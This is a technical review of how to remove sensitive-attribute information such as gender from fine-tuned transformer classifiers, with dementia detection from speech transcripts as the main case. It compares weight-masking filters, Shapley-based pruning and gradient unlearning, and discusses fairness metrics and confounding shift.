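# Removing sensitive-attribute information from fine-tuned transformers: parameter ablation compared with adversarial training, adapters and representation editing

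## What it means to remove a sensitive attribute from a fine-tuned model

Removing a sensitive attribute from a language model means changing a trained classifier so that its decisions no longer depend on a personal characteristic such as gender, race or age. The problem arises wherever models classify people from what they write or say, in fields such as hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Withholding the attribute from the model is not enough, because the words themselves contain information about it. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a small network to predict an author's gender from a single tweet. It was correct 67.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Accuracy for race was 83.9%, though the race labels were based partly on the wording itself.

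### Fine-tuning and the parts of a transformer

Text classifiers of this kind usually start from a pre-trained model. Developers train a network on huge amounts of unlabelled text and then adapt it to particular tasks, an approach that has changed the whole field of language processing, according to Xiao and Zhu (2025) in *Pre-training*. Many of the experiments on attribute removal use BERT, a transformer that processes a passage in both directions. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that BERT is pre-trained to predict a hidden word from the words on either side. Fine-tuning, the adaptation step, continues training on a much smaller set of labelled examples, such as transcripts marked "dementia" or "healthy", and adjusts the weights to fit those labels.

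A transformer represents a text as a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of one), and revises them block by block. The starting vectors come from the embedding matrix, which holds one vector per token in the vocabulary. In the first of its two steps, each block uses an attention layer to bring in information from other tokens. Three matrices turn a token's vector x into a query (xW_Q), a key (xW_K) and a value (xW_V). The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each, gives a score. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the layer uses them to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors. A fourth matrix, W_O, maps the result back to the model's usual vector size.

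The feed-forward layer works on each token separately. Jurafsky and Martin write it as ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The attention and feed-forward layers both add their output to the running vector instead of replacing it, so gender information that enters early stays available to every later block unless something cancels it. BERT-base has 12 blocks, each with 12 parallel sets of attention matrices. The classification head, a small matrix on top of the blocks, converts the final vector into a score for each label. Some methods change only this head, and others change layers as far down as the embeddings.

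### How a classifier comes to rely on gender

Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, fine-tuned BERT-base to detect dementia from transcripts of speech. In one of their two datasets, the Pittsburgh corpus, people describe a drawing called the "Cookie Theft" picture. The model should learn signs of cognitive decline, but men and women may also describe the picture somewhat differently. If most of the training examples with dementia come from women, any phrasing that women favour helps to predict the label. Fine-tuning only reduces error on the training examples, so it does not distinguish clinical signs from gendered habits of speech. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, give differences in pronoun use as an example of such habits.

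Gender is a confounder here because it affects both the text and the label. As long as its link to the label stays the same, a classifier can rely on it with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy suffers under confounding shift, which Landeiro and Culotta (2018) define in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* as a variable Z influencing both the text X and the label Y while P(Y | Z) differs between training and test data. In their example, a classifier identifies smokers from their tweets. If 90% of the women and 50% of the men in the training data smoke, the classifier will treat feminine wording as evidence of smoking, and it will fail badly on a population where only 10% of the women smoke.

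Such a shift needs no change in the world. In the clinical notes that Ding and colleagues studied, 41.1% of notes from one source recorded drug abuse against 19.8% from the other, and they put the difference down mostly to how each site had sampled its notes. They also introduced the ratio that most of this work now uses to set the size of the shift, which for the dementia task reads

α = P(dementia | female) / P(dementia | male).

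Suppose half the sample is female, half has dementia, and α = 3, so the dementia rate among women is three times the rate among men. The two rates must average one half, so 75% of the women and 25% of the men have dementia. At α = 1/3 the figures swap. In a set of 480 examples, the size Sheng and colleagues used for training, the counts are as follows.

| α | Women with dementia (of 240) | Men with dementia (of 240) | Accuracy of the rule "woman means dementia" |
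|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 180 | 60 | 75% |
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 50% |
| 1/3 | 60 | 180 | 25% |

A model that had learned only gender would perform reasonably well in training but worse than chance after the reversal. The overall proportions of women and dementia cases stay the same, so checking them would not reveal the change.

α = 3 is a stress test, and a harsh one. In the Pittsburgh corpus as collected, 126 of 183 women and 66 of 107 men have dementia, which makes α about 1.1. In the other corpus, a collection of interviews, it is about 0.8. To reach the extreme settings Sheng and colleagues had to draw the same transcripts repeatedly, and they list the resulting duplicates as a weakness of the study.

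Results on larger datasets are similar, though. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, trained classifiers with a ratio of about one to four between two groups, then reversed the ratio at test time while keeping the overall shares at one half. After ordinary training, accuracy on the group each model handled worst was 0.83 for detecting drug abuse, 0.51 for hate speech and 0.37 for predicting death in hospital patients. The confounder in these three tasks was the source of the text, and the same pattern appeared when it was sex, race or genre. Early stopping did not fix the problem, even when the test data were used to choose the stopping point.

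### Three aims that go by one name

Removing a sensitive attribute can mean that nobody can recover it from the model's internal vectors (leakage), that predictions do not differ between groups (output gap), or that accuracy holds up when the correlation between the attribute and the label changes (robustness). A method can achieve one of these aims and miss another.

Researchers measure leakage with a probe, a small classifier trained on a frozen model's internal vectors to predict the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg call an attribute "leaked" if a probe beats chance and "guarded" if no probe can. It is hard to show that an attribute is guarded, since a probe may fail just because it is weak. To reduce this risk, Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022), in *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, train five two-layer probes each time and report the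 best result. When they fine-tuned BERT-base to predict occupations from biographies with names and pronouns removed, their probe still recovered gender 67.2% of the time.

The output gap is a difference in a model's decisions between groups. *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection* (Gulzar, Riedhammer and colleagues, 2026) compares a classifier's errors on men and women when it was given vectors from a speech model. The classifier wrongly flagged healthy women as cognitively impaired more often than healthy men, by 13 to 18 percentage points depending on how the data had been balanced.

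Landeiro and Culotta state explicitly that their aim is robustness, not algorithmic fairness. A practical way to score robustness is to test one trained model at many values of α and fit a line through the results. *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (2023) uses the slope of that line, where zero means the shift makes no difference.

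Balancing the training data is the obvious first remedy. It helps robustness, but it does not stop leakage or reliably close the output gap. When Tan and colleagues discarded training examples until label and source were uncorrelated, average worst-group accuracy under the reversed correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.65, a larger gain than any of the more elaborate methods in their comparison achieved. Elazar and Goldberg balanced their tweets on both the label and the attribute, trained a model to predict whether a tweet mentions another user, and could still recover gender with 60.1% accuracy. Gulzar and colleagues' 13-point difference persisted in a dataset with equal numbers of men and women, and of healthy and impaired people. That dataset had only 156 people, which leaves about a dozen healthy women in each test split, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable, although its direction was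 the same in all three versions of their data.

A made-up example shows how leakage differs from the other two. It has 100 women and 100 men, half of each with dementia, and a model whose final vector has two numbers. Among both women and men, the first number is positive for 40 of the 50 people with dementia and 10 of the 50 healthy people. The second is +1 for every woman and −1 for every man. The classification head uses only the first number.

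This model predicts dementia for 50 women and 50 men with identical error rates in the two groups, yet a probe recovers gender every time from the second number in its hidden vector. *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (2021) measures leakage at both the hidden vector and the model's output. Here, leakage would be 100% at the hidden vector and 50%, which is chance, at the output.

Whether the model needs fixing depends on who will use it. It doesn't for someone who only wants its decisions. But if another team trains a new head on the model's vectors, using data where α = 3, that head can use the clean gender signal in them.

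The output gap and robustness are more closely related. Overall accuracy is an average over four groups: women with dementia, healthy women, men with dementia and healthy men. Changing α changes the share of people in each group, but this doesn't affect overall accuracy if the model is equally accurate for women and men with the same true label. Tan and colleagues write the condition as f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, meaning that once the true label is known, the prediction gives no further information about the confounder.

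The converse holds only loosely, because a classifier can be fairly robust even when its error rates differ by sex. In Gulzar and colleagues' balanced data, the classifier correctly classified 74% of impaired people of either sex and 86% of healthy men, but only 73% of healthy women. If those rates stayed fixed, accuracy would be about 78% at α = 3 and 75% at α = 1/3. The 13-point gap between healthy men and healthy women, which matters a good deal to the women, would therefore change accuracy by only about 3 points.

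Elazar and Goldberg prove that, in their balanced setting, removing all leakage of an attribute guarantees equal prediction rates across groups, though they found models without leakage very hard to obtain. The guarantee applies only to the population for which it was established. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no fixed representation that permits non-trivial classification can guarantee equal prediction rates once the mix of inputs shifts.

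### The measures

Write y for the true label, ŷ for the prediction and z for the attribute, with 1 standing for dementia.

**AUPRC**, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures task performance. Precision is the share of flagged people who have dementia, and recall is the share of people with dementia whom the model flags. Lowering the threshold for a positive prediction raises recall and usually costs precision, and AUPRC averages precision over the whole range:

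AUPRC = ∫₀¹ precision(r) dr, where r is recall.

A model that ranks people at random has an AUPRC about equal to the share of positives, which is 0.5 here. Ding and colleagues chose AUPRC because it discriminates better when positives are rare. Using AUPRC to measure robustness requires comparing it across values of α, because a single AUPRC gives no information about the sensitive attribute.

**ΔFPR** measures the output gap among healthy people:

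ΔFPR = | P(ŷ = 1 | female, y = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | male, y = 0) |.

Sheng and colleagues use the model's average predicted probability of dementia among people who don't have it. They prefer this measure when α varies because α controls how many people with dementia are in each group.

**ΔSP**, for statistical parity, measures the output gap over everyone:

ΔSP = | P(ŷ = 1 | female) − P(ŷ = 1 | male) |.

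ΔSP makes sense as a target only on a balanced test set, which is what Sheng and colleagues use. At α = 3, a perfect classifier would flag 75% of women and 25% of men, giving a ΔSP of 0.5, and reducing it would require introducing errors.

**The true-positive-rate gap** also measures the output gap, and it suits tasks with many labels, such as the 28 occupations in the biography data. For each label c,

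Gap(c) = P(ŷ = c | female, y = c) − P(ŷ = c | male, y = c),

and the usual summary is the root mean square over all C labels, √( (1/C) Σ Gap(c)² ). With two labels, the gap for "healthy" is ΔFPR under another name, apart from the sign. *Null It Out* (2020) found that the gap widens as label and attribute become more correlated in the training data. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022) cautions against relying on it in exactly those conditions, because debiasing then lowers task performance as well.

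**Balanced probe accuracy** measures leakage. It averages the probe's accuracy over the K groups:

(1/K) Σ P(ẑ = k | z = k), where ẑ is the probe's guess.

Chance-level balanced accuracy is 1/K for K groups. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) uses plain accuracy instead, which can mislead when one group is larger. In the Pittsburgh corpus, a probe that always predicted "woman" would be right 63% of the time. Averaging accuracy over groups corrects for unequal group sizes but not for a correlation between attribute and label. At α = 3, a probe that detected only dementia and predicted "woman" whenever it was present would reach 75% balanced accuracy, even if the vectors held no information about gender beyond the diagnosis. Elazar and Goldberg therefore train and test their probes on data in which the attribute is evenly split within each label, even when the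 model itself learned from skewed data. Leakage figures from studies that skip this step don't separate information about the attribute from information about the label.

Some papers combine several measures into one score. *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* weights accuracy at one half, and the true-positive-rate gap and leakage at one quarter each. A method can raise its score by improving whichever measure is easiest to improve, so the separate figures are more useful for comparing methods.

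### Four places to intervene

The four families of methods differ in what they change. Ablation sets to zero the existing weights that the model appears to use for the attribute. Sheng and colleagues' Dual Filter, for example, finds these weights by comparing a model tuned for dementia with one tuned for gender. Adversarial training changes the objective by adding a second classifier, trained to predict the attribute from the internal vectors, and adjusting the model so that this classifier fails. Adapters and difference subnetworks put the debiasing into added parameters, which users can remove to restore the original model. Representation editing changes the internal vectors, for example by projecting away the directions from which a probe can read gender.

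## The case for zeroing the weights that learn the attribute

Ablation needs little beyond ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who already has a dementia classifier fine-tunes the network again on gender labels, records how far each weight moves, and sets the weights that moved most to zero in the dementia classifier. Sheng and colleagues see an advantage over earlier methods in not having to balance a second loss term against the first or insert a new module. They also value the control it gives. A developer can adjust the share of weights to zero after training, whereas a method that builds debiasing into the loss usually needs a new training run for each setting.

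The approach assumes that the weights that change most while a network learns gender are also the ones through which the task model uses gender.

### The Confounder Filter

Wang, Wu and Xing (2018) introduced the idea for medical scans and recordings of brain activity in *Removing Confounding Factors Associated Weights in Deep Neural Networks*. They divide a network into two parts. The lower part g, with weights θ, turns an input X into a vector, and the top part f, with weights φ, turns that vector into a prediction. Their method, the Confounder Filter, has four steps.

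1. Train the whole network on the task labels y. This gives the weights θ̂ and φ̂.
2. Keep θ̂ fixed and continue training the top layer, now to predict the confounder s.
3. For each top-layer weight i, average the absolute size of its updates over the n steps of this second phase: πᵢ = (1/n) Σₜ |Δφᵢ,ₜ|.
4. Go back to φ̂ and set weight i to zero if πᵢ is above a threshold τ.

Wang and colleagues chose τ to zero roughly the top 20 to 25% of the weights. All other weights keep their values from step 1, so the second phase only determines the mask.

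The earlier example of a final vector with one number for dementia and one for gender shows why this can work. A head trained at α = 3 might give the dementia number a weight of 1 and the gender number a weight of 0.5, which is the shortcut. When the head then trains on gender, the gender weight might rise from 0.5 to, say, 3, while the dementia weight moves from 1 towards 0. The gender weight changes more, so the filter zeroes it and the classifier uses only the dementia number. If the head had never used the gender number, that weight would already have been zero and the filter would have done no harm.

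The attribute labels can come from a separate dataset because the second phase uses only inputs and confounder labels. A clinic whose records lack patients' gender could therefore find the weights with someone else's data. Wang and colleagues tried this with lung scans. Their healthy scans came from one collection and their cancer scans from another, which had used a contrast agent, so contrast was the confounder. The contrast labels came from a third dataset, but it was a processed version of the cancer collection with the same number of patients (69), so the trial is weak evidence of how well the filter works with independent data.

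They tested the filter on four tasks.

| Task | Confounder | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting confusion from EEG (10 students) | Student's identity | 73.3% | 75.0% |
| Outlining the heart's right ventricle on scans (16 patients) | Patient's identity | 0.9477 | 0.9565 |
| Detecting lung cancer on CT scans | Contrast agent | Five image networks | All five improved |
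| Detecting brain tumours | Gender | The same five networks | Most improved; VGG19 got worse |

These gains are small and hard to interpret. The 73.3% for EEG (brain-wave recordings) comes from another group's earlier paper, not from a run of the same code without the filter. The EEG data also cover only 100 viewings, with ten students watching ten video clips each. The heart comparison is more direct because Wang and colleagues ran both versions themselves.

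More seriously, none of the four tests measured whether the network depended less on the confounder. In the lung experiment, the test images came from the same two collections as the training images, so contrast was still correlated with cancer. A network that stopped using contrast should have lost accuracy on such a test, or at best kept it. The improvement therefore suggests that zeroing some top-layer weights helped for another reason, perhaps by reducing overfitting. The brain experiment has a similar flaw, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The healthy images were MRA scans and the tumour images were CT scans, so a network could tell them apart by scan type alone.

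To check their premise that the task and the confounder use different weights, they plotted how often eight top-layer weights changed in each phase. The patterns differed, which they took as confirmation. But eight weights is a small sample for that conclusion, and the patterns could differ even if the task and the confounder shared many weights.

### Extending the filter through a transformer

A transformer's top layer is a tiny part of the model. For a two-label task, BERT-base's classification head has 768 × 2 = 1,536 weights out of roughly 110 million. Sheng and colleagues suspected that training only this head on gender would miss most of the weights associated with it, so they designed the Extended Confounding Filter (ECF) to search lower layers as well.

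ECF starts from a 12-block BERT-base model fine-tuned for dementia and saves a copy. It then trains the model on gender 14 times, each time with more of the network free to change. The first run frees only the head, as in the original Confounder Filter. The second also frees block 12, the third adds block 11, and so on until the last run frees everything down to the token embeddings. In each run, ECF tracks updates to the head, the six matrices of every free block (W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O, W₁ and W₂) and, in the last run, the embedding matrix. It normalises the updates within each matrix, averages them over the training batches, and marks the top 15% of positions in each matrix. It then sets those positions to zero in the saved dementia model.

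The gender classifier is trained only on transcripts from healthy people, so it has to learn differences between how men and women talk. At α = 3, a classifier trained on everyone could do well by detecting dementia, and its largest updates would then be to weights that detect dementia.

Sheng and colleagues concede that ECF scales poorly because it retrains the model at every layer. A 24-block model would need 26 runs for gender. They also tried unfreezing only from the top down and left other combinations to future work.

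### Dual Filter and its three masks

ECF selects the same share of weights from every matrix, even one that gender training barely changed. It also measures gender updates from a starting point that dementia training has already altered. Dual Filter (DF) avoids both problems. It fine-tunes two copies of one pre-trained checkpoint, one for dementia and the other for gender, again on healthy speakers only. For each copy, it ranks the weights of the whole network by how much they changed and keeps the top k%. The ranking excludes the head because it serves a different task in each copy and would probably change most in both.

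DF then combines the two lists into a mask. For example, in a network of ten weights with k = 40, each list has four entries. Dementia training might change weights {1, 2, 3, 4} most, and gender training {3, 4, 5, 6}.

| Mask | Weights set to zero | How these weights behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | {3, 4} | Moved a lot in both trainings |
| Difference | {5, 6} | Moved a lot for gender but not for dementia |
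| Joint | {3, 4, 5, 6} | Moved a lot for gender |

The zeros go into the copy tuned for dementia. No mask zeros weights 1, 2 or 7 to 10. The joint mask consists only of the gender list.

Each of the smaller masks has an advantage. If the model learned gender as a shortcut during dementia training, it presumably did so in weights that respond to both, and the intersection mask removes those weights. But removing them may also remove information about dementia. The difference mask spares the weights that dementia training changed most, so it should do less damage to the task, but it may miss the shortcut. Sheng and colleagues suggest choosing the mask to suit the dataset.

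Only the joint mask zeroes k% of the network. An intersection mask needs a k well above 10 to cover 10% of the network. If the two rankings were unrelated, k would need to be about 32, since 0.32 × 0.32 ≈ 0.10. The difference mask grows until k reaches about 40 and then shrinks, because longer lists overlap more.

DF needs two fine-tuning runs regardless of the model's depth, and the compute it needs grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. After those runs, changing k only means cutting the same two lists at a different point. Sheng and colleagues tried every whole-number value of k from 0 to 60.

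### Results on dementia detection

Sheng and colleagues tested both filters on BERT-base with two collections of speech. They used the last transcript from each of 290 people in the Pittsburgh corpus, and 394 transcripts from 70 people in the Carolinas Conversation Collection, a set of interviews about health and everyday life. Women gave 323 of those 394 transcripts. Each model had 480 examples for training, 120 for validation and 150 for testing. They trained models at α = 0.2, 0.33, 1, 3 and 5, and tested each at the reciprocal, so a model trained at 0.2 was tested at 5.

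Before applying any filter, they compared how well an ordinary fine-tuned model detected dementia in each sex. On the Pittsburgh data, AUPRC for men and women differed by 0.055 on average, and by 0.068 after they balanced the data. On the Carolinas data, the difference was 0.152 before balancing and 0.102 after. They read this as confounding by gender, but a gap would also appear if dementia were harder to detect in one sex's speech.

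Masking only the head, as in the original Confounder Filter, did not reduce the bias. A plausible reason is that BERT's final vector, unlike the one in the two-number example, spreads information about gender over many of its 768 entries. After 15% of its weights are zeroed, the head can still get this information from the remaining entries.

With ECF, dementia detection performance did not fall much until the masks reached the lower blocks, and in some settings AUPRC rose above that of the intact model. Masking 25% or 35% of each matrix caused a sharp drop in performance after several layers, while masking 5% was enough to cut ΔFPR substantially in some configurations.

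The token embeddings were far more fragile, and removing even a small fraction of them changed performance drastically. Sheng and colleagues leave the reason open, but it may be that the weights were ranked by how much fine-tuning changed them. Fine-tuning essentially changes a token's vector only when that token occurs in the training texts. BERT has about 30,000 tokens, so 15% of the embedding matrix equals about 4,600 complete token vectors. Short descriptions of a single drawing probably use fewer distinct tokens than that. If so, the 15% of entries with the largest updates would include almost every entry for the words people said, and zeroing them would erase most of the input.

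DF's best-known result is on the Pittsburgh data at α = 0.2, where zeroing 10% of the network's weights with the intersection mask lowered AUPRC from 0.83 to 0.80 and ΔFPR from 0.23 to 0.03. In the published conference version, Sheng and colleagues give the starting values as 0.82 and 0.22, a negligible difference. Both filters also reduced ΔSP on a balanced test set.

No single mask was best throughout. In a comparison at α = 3 that also included two adapter methods, the difference mask gave the best trade-off on the Pittsburgh data and ECF gave the best on the Carolinas data. The joint mask was the weakest of DF's three, with task performance similar to ECF's or slightly worse at the same number of zeros. This casts some doubt on the basic premise, because the joint mask applies it most literally by removing the weights that change most for gender, while the masks that did better also used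 the dementia ranking.

The large drop in ΔFPR could also arise if masking merely made the model less confident. Sheng and colleagues compute ΔFPR from average predicted probabilities, whereas AUPRC depends only on how the model ranks people, so lower confidence would reduce ΔFPR without changing AUPRC. Suppose healthy men receive an average probability of 0.40 and healthy women 0.17, a gap of 0.23. If masking moved every prediction seven-eighths of the way towards 0.5, the averages would become 0.49 and 0.46, and the gap would shrink to 0.03 without changing anyone's rank. Zeroing some ten million weights could plausibly have this effect. One could check by resetting the decision threshold after masking so that the model flags as many people as before, then counting the healthy men and women it flags, but Sheng and colleagues do not report that count.

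The fall in AUPRC from 0.83 to 0.80 is also a little surprising. The test set reverses the correlation between gender and dementia, so a classifier that stops using gender should rank people better on it. Any gain from removing the shortcut was therefore smaller than the loss in dementia detection. ECF sometimes improves on the intact model, which is better evidence that masking can remove a harmful shortcut, though Sheng and colleagues can't yet explain why this happens only in some cases.

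The datasets are also small. At α = 0.2, a training set of 480 contains 200 examples from healthy women, but the Pittsburgh corpus has only 57 healthy women. The matching 150-example test set, at α = 5, has about 12 examples from healthy women, and the female false-positive rate used in ΔFPR is calculated from those. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge the small datasets and the duplicates, but they do not say whether they split people into training and test sets before resampling. If they did not, some transcripts could appear in both.

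The 10% setting is one of many values of k that Sheng and colleagues plotted. A developer without test data in which the correlation is reversed would need another way to choose k, and the experiments don't provide one. Sheng and colleagues expect the methods to work on any transformer and on attributes with more than two values, but they tested only one model and one two-valued attribute.

### Whether a large update marks the right weight

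A large update during gender training shows where a network can learn gender. The dementia model may use gender somewhere else.

The weights that encode gender best may hardly change when the model is fine-tuned to classify gender. Suppose a middle block of the pre-trained model already produces a clean gender signal, for instance from references to a husband or wife. A gender classifier can then reach high accuracy by connecting its head to that signal, with little change to the block. The block would rank low and would not be masked, even if the dementia model relied heavily on its signal. DF is particularly prone to this problem because its ranking excludes the head, where most of the change would occur.

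Averaging absolute updates adds its own noise. A weight that rises by 0.001 and then falls by 0.001 gets the same score as one that rises by 0.001 twice, even though its net change is zero.

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues tested update size as a guide to location, though for tasks and not for sensitive attributes. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), they looked for the weights responsible for what a model learns in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, on 13 tasks. For a candidate set of weights, they kept the fine-tuned values inside the set, restored the pre-trained values everywhere else, and measured accuracy:

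θ(γ) = γ ⊙ θ_fine-tuned + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pre-trained,

where γ is 1 for weights in the set and 0 for the others. When they searched for the best set by optimisation, 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500, recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. The weights that had moved most did much worse at such small sizes. Panigrahi and colleagues conclude that movement gives a set that is neither compact nor closely tied to the task.

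They still started their search from the weights with the largest updates, and many of those weights stayed in the final set. Update size seems to be a reasonable first guess, but it needs a second step, which neither ECF nor DF has.

The choice of optimiser may make the problem worse. Panigrahi and colleagues found their compact sets using plain stochastic gradient descent. When they switched to AdamW, which Sheng and colleagues used, single-task models had no compact set that worked well unless training penalised the total movement of the weights. AdamW rescales each weight's step by the typical size of its gradients, which reduces the differences used to rank weights by their updates. Models trained with AdamW on eight tasks at once did have compact sets, so the optimiser doesn't rule them out. But DF trains each copy on one task, and its published settings list no penalty on weight movement.

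In all these studies, nobody knows where the information really is. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing the location themselves. They trained language models on facts about 1,200 invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They split the people into six groups and let each group's facts update only a randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied several methods for removing facts about some of the people, and checked whether the weights that changed were the ones that stored those facts. Their score is the probability that a weight that stores the facts ranks above one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance.

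None of the ordinary methods scored much above chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise of them, SimNPO, scored 0.515, even though its outputs revealed almost as little as those of a method given the true locations, which scored 0.915. So training against a piece of information changed the weights that stored it hardly more than the other weights. The comparison with gender is imperfect because Boglioni and colleagues studied forgetting, while DF studies learning, and because they scattered the facts at random, which a network might not do with gender. Still, theirs is the only one of these tests in which the right weights are known, and they could not identify those weights from the size of the changes or any other score they tried.

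### Zero and the pre-trained value

In a classification head, each weight connects one entry of the final vector to one label, so setting the weight to zero removes that entry's effect on the label's score. The head is added for fine-tuning, so this discards no pre-trained values. But setting a weight to zero inside a pre-trained block discards its pre-trained value as well as what fine-tuning changed.

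Fine-tuning changes each weight very little. Sheng and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001, and AdamW typically changes a weight by about that much or less per step. With 480 examples, 20 epochs and an assumed batch size of 16, training takes 600 steps. A weight could move by about 0.006 if every step went in the same direction, or about half that because the learning rate falls during training. Weights in BERT are typically a few hundredths in size, so zeroing one mostly removes the value set in pre-training, although Sheng and colleagues describe their target as bias learned during fine-tuning.

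This affects the difference mask most. Its weights are those that gender training moved a lot and dementia training moved less, so many of them are still close to their pre-trained values in the dementia model. Zeroing them cannot undo much of what that model learned. It could still help by blocking a gender signal that was present before fine-tuning and that the dementia model had learned to use. But it would do so by damaging the pre-trained model, which could also affect other things the model needs.

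Experiments elsewhere confirm that the replacement value matters. Panigrahi and colleagues set the weights outside their chosen set to zero instead of restoring them. Without retraining, the model failed at its task even when only 10% of all weights were zeroed. Sheng and colleagues also zeroed 10%, but AUPRC fell by only 0.03. The two experiments differ in model, task and choice of weights, so the contrast proves little, but it suggests that DF's masks fall on weights that contribute little to the dementia model's performance.

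Research on pruning, which removes weights to make networks smaller, gives some support for setting weights to zero. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) found that networks performed significantly better with pruned weights frozen at zero than at their random initial values, although the initial values sometimes did better when pruning was heavy. The paper's explanation is that successful pruning rules tend to pick weights that training was already moving towards zero. The finding may not carry over to weights ranked by their gender updates, because that ranking doesn't favour weights moving towards zero and pre-trained values are far from random.

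Instead of zeroing the selected weights, one could reset them to their pre-trained values. If resetting them closed the gap, fine-tuning had put the shortcut in those weights; if only zeroing closed it, the signal was there before fine-tuning. Both copies in DF start from the same pre-trained checkpoint, so this test would need no further training, but Sheng and colleagues do not report it.

### The missing random mask

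Neither Wang and colleagues nor Sheng and colleagues report results for a random mask of the same size. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from choosing gender-related weights and how much from removing weights at all. The comparison is especially important for ΔFPR, because random damage could also make a model less confident and so shrink the gap.

DF's three masks are a partial substitute. Task performance differs between masks of equal size, so the choice of weights has some effect on it. But Sheng and colleagues describe the trends as similar across all three masks, even though the intersection and difference masks share no weights at any given k. Masks of equal size can still overlap, because they come from different values of k. If such different selections narrow the gap in much the same way, the number of weights zeroed may matter more than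 which ones are chosen.

An experiment on a different kind of edit shows that omitting this control can mislead. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) studied a method that makes a language model more truthful by adding vectors to the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen with probes. With the standard edit, the chosen heads clearly beat random ones. When Wang and Veitch optimised the edit, the chosen heads did about as well as fine-tuning the model for truthfulness. That would ordinarily seem like strong evidence that truthfulness is located in those heads, but 16 random heads often did just as well, as did 5 of 24 single heads picked at random.

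This doesn't carry over directly to ablation, because an optimised edit can insert new behaviour almost anywhere, whereas zeroing leaves only the size and type of mask to adjust. The first half of the experiment is the closer parallel, and there the random control supported the chosen location. A random mask might likewise support DF's choice of weights. Testing one would take little compute because it needs no training, and repeating the test a few dozen times would show how much ΔFPR and AUPRC vary by chance.

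Even beating random masks would not show that these are the best weights to change. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues more generally that a successful edit at a suggested location does not establish that the location was necessary, or that another would not have worked better. Evidence is mixed on whether knowing the right location helps. In Boglioni and colleagues' tests, a very simple forgetting method that changed only the true storage weights matched or beat more sophisticated ones. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which accurate knowledge of where information had been inserted did not predict which weights were better to change.

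## Other ways to choose which parameters to remove

Other methods estimate how much each weight, neuron or attention head contributes to the model's bias, rather than tracking weight updates. They therefore don't depend on a second network learning gender in the same parameters as the biased model. But the developer needs a way to measure the model's bias, and some methods also need pairs of texts that differ only in the sensitive attribute.

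### Comparing texts with and without the attribute

In *BiasWipe*, Mamta, Chigrupaatii and Ekbal (2024) worked on classifiers that flag toxic comments. Such a classifier can learn to treat an identity word as a sign of toxicity. In their training data, taken from Wikipedia discussion pages, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Their method has four steps.

1. Collect harmless template sentences that contain the identity word and that the classifier wrongly flags, such as "hug lesbian".
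2. Delete the identity word from each sentence, which here leaves "hug".
3. Estimate how much each weight contributes to the prediction, separately for the two sets.
4. Subtract the second set of scores from the first, and set the 100 weights with the largest difference to zero.

The contribution is a Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. It is the average change in the output v when weight i joins a subset S of the other weights:

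φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

With n weights there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ subsets to sum over, so for a transformer the value has to be an approximation.

Mamta and colleagues removed weights from BERT in three rounds, for "gay", "homosexual" and "lesbian". They measured bias as the sum of the gaps between each identity term's false positive rate and the overall rate. This sum fell from 6.1 to 2.4, which over roughly 50 terms is an average gap of about 0.12 before and 0.05 after. Accuracy on real comments fell from 96.8% to 96.3%. The first round used only sentences with "gay" but lowered the sum to 3.8, so the weights it removed affected other terms too. The sum also fell from 7.3 to 2.8 in RoBERTa and from 3.7 to 1.1 in GPT-2.

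Three rounds remove at most 300 weights, while Dual Filter removes about ten million. Zeroing 300 random weights would almost certainly have no effect, so the choice of weights clearly matters. Accuracy on the templates, half of which are toxic, rose from 83.3% to 85.1%. This counts against the explanation that the 300 weights raise toxicity scores in general, so that removing them lowers false positives for every term. A larger concern is that the weights were chosen on the same templates used to measure bias, so the improvement may be smaller on new sentences.

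BiasWipe also seems hard to apply to the dementia task. No single word in a transcript marks the speaker as a woman, so there is no word to delete.

*The Devil Is in the Neurons* (2024) attributes bias to neurons instead of weights. Its score, integrated gap gradients, measures how much each neuron contributes to the gap between a model's predictions for two groups. The score adds up the gradient of that gap as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value.

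Yu, Jeoung and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearning Bias in Language Models by Partitioning Gradients*, need paired sentences too, but only ordinary gradients. Their method, partitioned contrastive gradient unlearning (PCGU), uses 240 pairs that mention an occupation and differ only in "he" or "she". For each pair they compute two gradients, one for the probability of each pronoun. They then split every weight matrix into rows or columns and compare the two gradients for each piece i:

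similarity(i) = (∇₁ⁱ · ∇₂ⁱ) / (‖∇₁ⁱ‖ ‖∇₂ⁱ‖).

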